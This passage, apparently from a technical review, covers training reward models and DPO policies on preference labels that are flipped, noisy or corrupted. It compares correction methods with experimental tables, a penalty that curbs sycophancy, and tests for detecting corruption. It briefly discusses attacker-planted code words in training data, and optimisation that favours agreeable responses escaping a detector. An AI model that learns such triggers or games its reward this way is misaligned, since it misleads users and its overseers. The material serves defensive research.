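a′ = ((1 − ε)a − εb) / (1 − 2ε)

The corrected loss therefore subtracts some of the loss for the opposite label. Without the division by 1 − 2ε, its average would be (1 − 2ε)a. The division restores the average to a but also magnifies the random variation. For a pair with reward margin m, flips give the corrected loss a standard deviation of |m|√(ε(1 − ε)) / (1 − 2ε). At a margin of 2, that is 1.3 when ε is 0.2 and 4.9 when ε is 0.4. Leaving out the division would not move the minimum or reduce the number of labels needed.

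For DPO, the corrected loss on a recorded label simplifies to

−log σ(m) − m · ε / (1 − 2ε)

The extra term adds the same amount to every pair's weight in the gradient, 0.33 at ε = 0.2. If the policy gives probability 0.95 to a correct label and 0.05 to a flipped one, their weights rise from 0.05 and 0.95 to 0.38 and 1.28. The flipped pair then has 3.3 times the weight of the correct one instead of 19 times, so the correct majority has more influence. If a fraction q of recorded labels favour response A, the fitted preference is

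p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With 20% flips, this turns a recorded preference of 68% back into the original 80%. The same correction works for reward models.

The result is sensitive to the assumed flip rate. In this example, assuming 10% gives a fitted preference of 72.5%, and assuming 30% gives 95%. At 32% or more, the loss has no minimum and the margin grows without limit. A policy that can memorise individual pairs has this problem at any assumed rate above zero, because it can keep lowering the loss by raising the margin of every recorded winner, including the mislabelled ones.

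Adjusting for a single flip rate also can't reverse which of two responses is preferred, since it only moves preferences further from 50%. In the earlier example, hurried annotators reduced the recorded preference for correcting a user's false belief to 40%. Assuming a flip rate of 20% would lower it to 33%, which makes the systematic error larger.

An older alternative, conservative DPO, adds ε times the loss for the opposite label instead of subtracting it. This caps the policy's confidence in any label at 1 − ε, which limits memorisation. But it also shrinks margins that the noise has already shrunk. At ε = 0.2, a recorded preference of 68% becomes 61%.

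Chowdhury and colleagues tested these losses by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. They flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 with plain DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with robust DPO, the same as with clean labels. When they trained reward models on flipped labels and ran reinforcement learning against them, the reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with the conservative one and 0.94 with the robust one.

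The separate reward model therefore gave no extra protection in this test. But the comparison between the two routes is rough, because plain DPO's reward ranged from 0.72 to 0.93 during training. The task was also easy, since there was only one quality to learn and the close calls had been removed.

On HH-RLHF, where the true flip rate is unknown, Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates from 10% to 40%. A rate of 10% worked best, well below the 24% that one might infer from annotator agreement. This is a reason to tune the rate on held-out data, although held-out labels can share the training labels' errors.

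### Flip rates that vary between pairs

Xu and colleagues, whose experiments with length-dependent flips appeared earlier, proposed a method called FA-DPO that estimates a separate flip rate for each pair. If p is the policy's probability for the recorded choice and εᵢ the pair's flip rate, the loss is

−log((1 − εᵢ)p + εᵢ(1 − p))

A small model predicts εᵢ, the probability that a pair's label is flipped, from the responses' lengths, how unlikely they are under the policy, and their reward margin. A pair has no effect when εᵢ is 0.5, and pushes the policy toward the recorded loser when εᵢ is higher. When εᵢ is below 0.5, a pair has little influence if the policy gives the recorded preference a very low probability p. At εᵢ = 0.2, the pair's weight is 0.12 when p is 0.05 and 0.03 when p is 0.01, compared with nearly 1 in plain DPO.

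The table shows results for Pythia-1B. Each cell gives accuracy on clean pairs, followed by the win rate against the model before DPO.

| Dataset and method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH_Golden, plain DPO | 93.5 / 34.1 | 83.5 / 30.0 | 73.3 / 21.1 |
| HH_Golden, conservative DPO | 93.2 / 57.0 | 82.5 / 62.3 | 73.3 / 37.8 |
| HH_Golden, robust DPO | 96.7 / 82.8 | 87.8 / 53.6 | 73.7 / 58.1 |
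| HH_Golden, FA-DPO | 99.2 / 88.9 | 98.1 / 82.9 | 99.0 / 87.7 |
| UltraFeedback, plain DPO | 61.8 / 60.1 | 58.6 / 56.4 | 55.4 / 64.7 |
| UltraFeedback, conservative DPO | 62.6 / 67.8 | 59.0 / 66.1 | 56.7 / 66.6 |
| UltraFeedback, robust DPO | 65.9 / 56.7 | 61.7 / 54.9 | 56.9 / 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | 67.2 / 68.5 | 69.8 / 66.9 | 71.0 / 69.8 |

With 30% of labels flipped, robust DPO was hardly more accurate than plain DPO, while FA-DPO lost almost no accuracy on HH_Golden. The test favoured FA-DPO, because Xu and colleagues generated the flips with the same kind of model that FA-DPO fits. FA-DPO also has to train its flip-rate model early, before the policy memorises the wrong labels. Without this warm-up, accuracy on HH_Golden with 20% of labels flipped was 77–85% instead of 97–99%.

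FA-DPO cannot represent annotators' preference for long answers. Its flip rate depends on length only through the average length of the two responses and the size of the difference between them, so the rate is the same whichever response won. Annotators who favour length make mistakes mainly when the better response is shorter. Correcting this would require a flip rate that depends on which response is longer.

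*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* introduces RW-DPO, which gives each pair its own reliability w instead of predicting errors from features. The recorded choice then has probability wp + (1 − w)(1 − p), where p is its probability under DPO's preference model. Training starts with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the reliabilities and the policy. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the policy clearly contradicts the label. The penalty stops growing as w approaches zero, so a strong enough contradiction can reverse the label completely.

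In the main test, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with some labels flipped at random. A reward model compared each policy's responses with those of a baseline policy trained by plain DPO on the unflipped labels. The table gives win rates against this baseline, so 50% means the policy was as good as the baseline.

| Method | 0% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
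|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO, true flip rate | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO, true flip rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Robust DPO recovered most of the lost performance when 10% of labels were flipped but only about a third at 30%, even though it was given the true flip rate. At every flip rate, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, another recent method that adjusts pairs individually, beat the policy trained on unflipped labels.

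The success of RW-DPO and PLC-DPO probably doesn't come from detecting the flipped labels. RW-DPO reduced the weight of only 30–31% of the flipped pairs, along with 11–13% of the others. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance, yet it did just as well. Both methods also improved on plain DPO when no labels were flipped. They may be correcting errors already in UltraFeedback or keeping the policy from fitting individual labels too closely.

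In a simulation with a linear model, robust DPO restored the size of the margins without improving the rankings. Averaged over random flip rates from 10% to 40%, the error relative to the size of the true weights was 0.632 for plain DPO and 0.406 for robust DPO. But the angle between the learned and true weights, which determines how the model ranks responses, was 0.383 for both.

Neither robust DPO nor RW-DPO removed much of the systematic error when the label flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The angle was 0.591 for plain DPO, 0.592 for robust DPO and 0.566 for RW-DPO, compared with 0.153 when the flips were undone. Correcting for noise that isn't there can also increase error. With no flips, robust DPO's relative error was 0.445, compared with 0.162 for plain DPO and 0.178 for RW-DPO.

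### Filtering and capping suspicious pairs

Reward models can use similar methods. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024), each pair has an error term δ that can explain away a label the reward model finds implausible. The method, R3M, minimises

−log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l) + δ) + c|δ|

where w is the recorded winner, l the loser and c a constant between 0 and 1. The penalty keeps δ at zero for most pairs. When the margin is below log(1/c − 1), δ makes up the difference, so no pair can have a weight above c. With c at 0.3, a flipped pair that would have had a weight of 0.95 has a weight of 0.3, while a well-learned correct pair keeps its weight of 0.05. If 10% of pairs are flipped, their share of the total weight falls from 68% to 40%.

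Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can learn the true reward, but only if the share of wrong labels shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. If annotators make mistakes at a constant rate, the proven upper bound on the error stays above zero however much data is added.

The R3M experiments used three simulated robots. In the hardest setting, the labels were reversed on the clearest quarter of the pairs. Policies trained with ordinary reward models earned 8–21% of what policies trained on the true reward earned, and R3M raised this to 16–26%. Reversing clear preferences was very damaging in these experiments, unlike in Wu's experiments on HH-RLHF, where flips on easy pairs did less harm than flips on hard ones.

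R3M can also be added to DPO. With Llama-2 7B and no deliberately flipped labels, it raised the win rate against the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. Discarding pairs with low margins and retraining did about as well on summaries (62.6%) but worse than plain DPO on dialogue (55.1%).

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model selects the pairs whose labels it rates most plausible, and the other model trains on them. This swap makes a model less likely to keep reinforcing its own mistakes. The models discard a share of pairs equal to the estimated noise rate. The table gives accuracy for 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward models trained on HH-RLHF.

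| Labels flipped | HH-RLHF, ordinary | HH-RLHF, paired models | RewardBench, ordinary | RewardBench, paired models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.1 | 72.4 | 66.5 | 77.6 |
| 20% | 66.5 | 70.4 | 65.8 | 76.2 |
| 40% | 60.0 | 61.1 | 64.4 | 74.4 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the 9.9-point gain on RewardBench with 40% of labels flipped, but the gain was larger, at 11.1 points, with no added flips. On HH-RLHF's own test pairs, the gain shrank from 4.3 points to 1.1 as flips increased. The method produces better reward models, but these figures don't show that it makes them more resistant to random noise.

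Filters that discard low-margin labels can also make a systematic error worse. If 60% of labels on responses to false beliefs favour agreement, both reward models will learn to favour it. The labels that favour correction will then have the lowest margins, so the filter will discard the honest annotators' labels first.

### Learning weights from trusted data

A small set of trusted labels gives developers a standard that does not depend on the majority. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) weights each training pair to give the reward model a low loss on trusted pairs. The researchers calculate how slightly increasing each weight would change that loss after training, then adjust the weights and repeat.

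The training data contained about 156,000 preferences from visitors to Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. The trusted set contained 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and coding, labelled by qualified people or automatic checks. On separate pairs of the same kind, the weights reduced the loss from 0.663 with ordinary training to 0.557. A model that gave every response a 50% chance of winning would have a loss of 0.693, so the model had learned little of use for these subjects from ordinary training.

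In another test, Driss and colleagues mixed in 10,000 pairs that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. The learned weights made up for the damage in almost all cases. Adding 110,000 AI labels from Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human labels did not improve on the human labels alone when all labels counted equally, but with learned weights the mixture did best.

Weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved models with up to 7 billion parameters, so developers need not repeat the expensive step of learning them for each model. The trusted pairs can also help in ordinary training. For every number of trusted pairs that Driss and colleagues tried, reserving 250 to set the weights and training on the rest gave the best results.

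Driss and colleagues analyse a linear model whose training labels are correct for half the inputs and slightly wrong for the other half. Ideal weights on the training examples remove the error as the dataset grows, while ordinary training followed by fine-tuning on a few trusted examples does not. The weighting works because the correct half is enough to learn the right rule. The method doesn't allow negative weights, so it can ignore a wrong label but not reverse it. If every label is wrong on one kind of prompt, such as prompts containing an attacker's code word, ignoring those labels leaves nothing to learn from on such prompts. Errors in the trusted set also affect the weights on all the other data.

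### Penalising agreement

When developers know which behaviour the labels wrongly favour, they can correct the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents optimisation from increasing sycophancy. The corrected reward is r(x, y) − λg, where g is again 1 for responses that endorse the user's false belief and 0 for the rest, and

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if this is negative. As before, m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/β) for responses that endorse the belief and those that don't. Among all policies that endorse the belief no more often than the base policy, this penalty gives the one closest to the uncorrected RLHF policy. It leaves the relative odds of any two corrections, or any two endorsements, unchanged.

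In the example where raters favour endorsement 62 to 38, the penalty λ is 0.49. At an optimisation pressure of 4, this penalty keeps the endorsement rate at the base policy's 20% instead of letting it rise to 64%. It doesn't remove the sycophancy already in the base policy. Doubling the penalty would reduce the rate to 3%.

The right penalty, λ, can depend on the optimisation pressure. In the earlier example where every endorsement scores 1 and 1% of corrections score 3, λ is 0.83 at a pressure of 1, 0.19 at 2 and zero at 3. Calculating λ for each prompt would also take a lot of computation. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest one penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief, which prevents an increase on average but not on every prompt.

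The method needs a reliable detector of agreement and a way to identify when the user's belief is false, so that it doesn't also penalise the policy for agreeing with users who are right. If the detector missed one endorsement in ten, the overall rate in the 62 to 38 example would rise from 20% to 29% at a pressure of 4 and to 78% at a pressure of 10, because optimisation would favour the endorsements that escape the penalty. Agreement expressed through tone or selective emphasis could be especially hard to detect.

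Shapira and colleagues have not tested the penalty themselves, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

### Why corruption is hard to detect

Accuracy on held-out pairs ignores the size of reward margins, so it barely changed in Wu's experiments with DeBERTa when 10% of training labels were flipped, even though the test labels were unaltered. If the test labels share a systematic error with the training labels, a reward model can score higher by learning that error. For example, if 60% of test labels favour agreement on pairs where a user states a false belief, a reward model that always prefers agreement scores 60% on those pairs, and one that always prefers the correction scores 40%.

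Statistical comparisons between models can detect smaller changes. McNemar's test counts the pairs that only one of two models ranks correctly. With 10% of labels flipped, the corrupted and clean DeBERTa models disagreed on roughly 970 of 8,552 test pairs, and the clean model was right on about 77 more of these than the corrupted one. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 31 between equally accurate models, so 77 is suspicious but not conclusive. Wu found that this test reliably detected corruption when at least 20% of labels were flipped. Comparing the margins of several models trained with different random seeds also detected it at 10%.

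These tests need a clean model for comparison, and the second also needs several training runs to show how much margins vary by chance. Developers with only one dataset of unknown quality have neither. Small margins might mean that many labels are wrong, that the responses are similar, or that the model is underconfident. For example, 68% of the labels on a pair of responses would favour one of them if annotators preferred it 80% of the time and 20% of labels were flipped, or if annotators preferred it 68% of the time and none were flipped.

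Finding individual errors is harder still. Suppose a pair's true reward margin is known and its label is equally likely to be reliable or reversed. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves that even the best possible test, using one label, is wrong with probability

1 / (1 + exp(|m|))

When annotators prefer the better response 80% of the time, 20% of their labels favour the worse one. Finding every flip in a dataset of 20,000 pairs would require margins of about 10, which corresponds to near-unanimous preferences. Real preference data contains many closer calls, so several independent labels per pair would be more informative than a better detection algorithm.

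### What a few verified labels can settle

In Li and Cai's case of two possible truths that cannot be distinguished using unlabelled data, the best way to combine two supervisors also depends on which truth holds. The best student learns from a mixture that gives the first supervisor 5/8 of the weight under one truth and 3/8 under the other. A single correct label is enough to identify which truth holds, because the two give different answers for every input.

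In general, weighting several supervisors for a linear student requires only a few missing facts about the truth, fewer than the number of supervisors. The number of clean labels needed therefore depends on the number of supervisors and the noise in the clean labels, not on the number of features the student has. This result, like the others in the paper, assumes squared loss.

Checking a small random sample of labels can estimate the overall flip rate. If 20% of labels are wrong, checking 400 gives an estimate with a standard error of 2 percentage points. But the overall rate can hide a systematic error, as in the earlier example with hurried annotators. A check of 400 labels there would find about 16 errors. That 4% rate would seem reassuring unless someone noticed that all 16 errors came from the 40 or so pairs about false beliefs.

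Random checks are even less useful against an attacker. If pairs with a code word make up 0.5% of the data, a random sample of 400 will contain two on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. Developers would do better to check more labels where they suspect a problem, such as on prompts that contain unusual words or come from a single annotator.

Correcting the labels may also work better than adjusting the training method. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, modified algorithms could not compensate when half the labels were wrong. The errors varied from question to question, so a correction based on one average error rate could not identify which labels to distrust. Fixing annotators' mistakes in a dataset of database queries, however, clearly raised accuracy.
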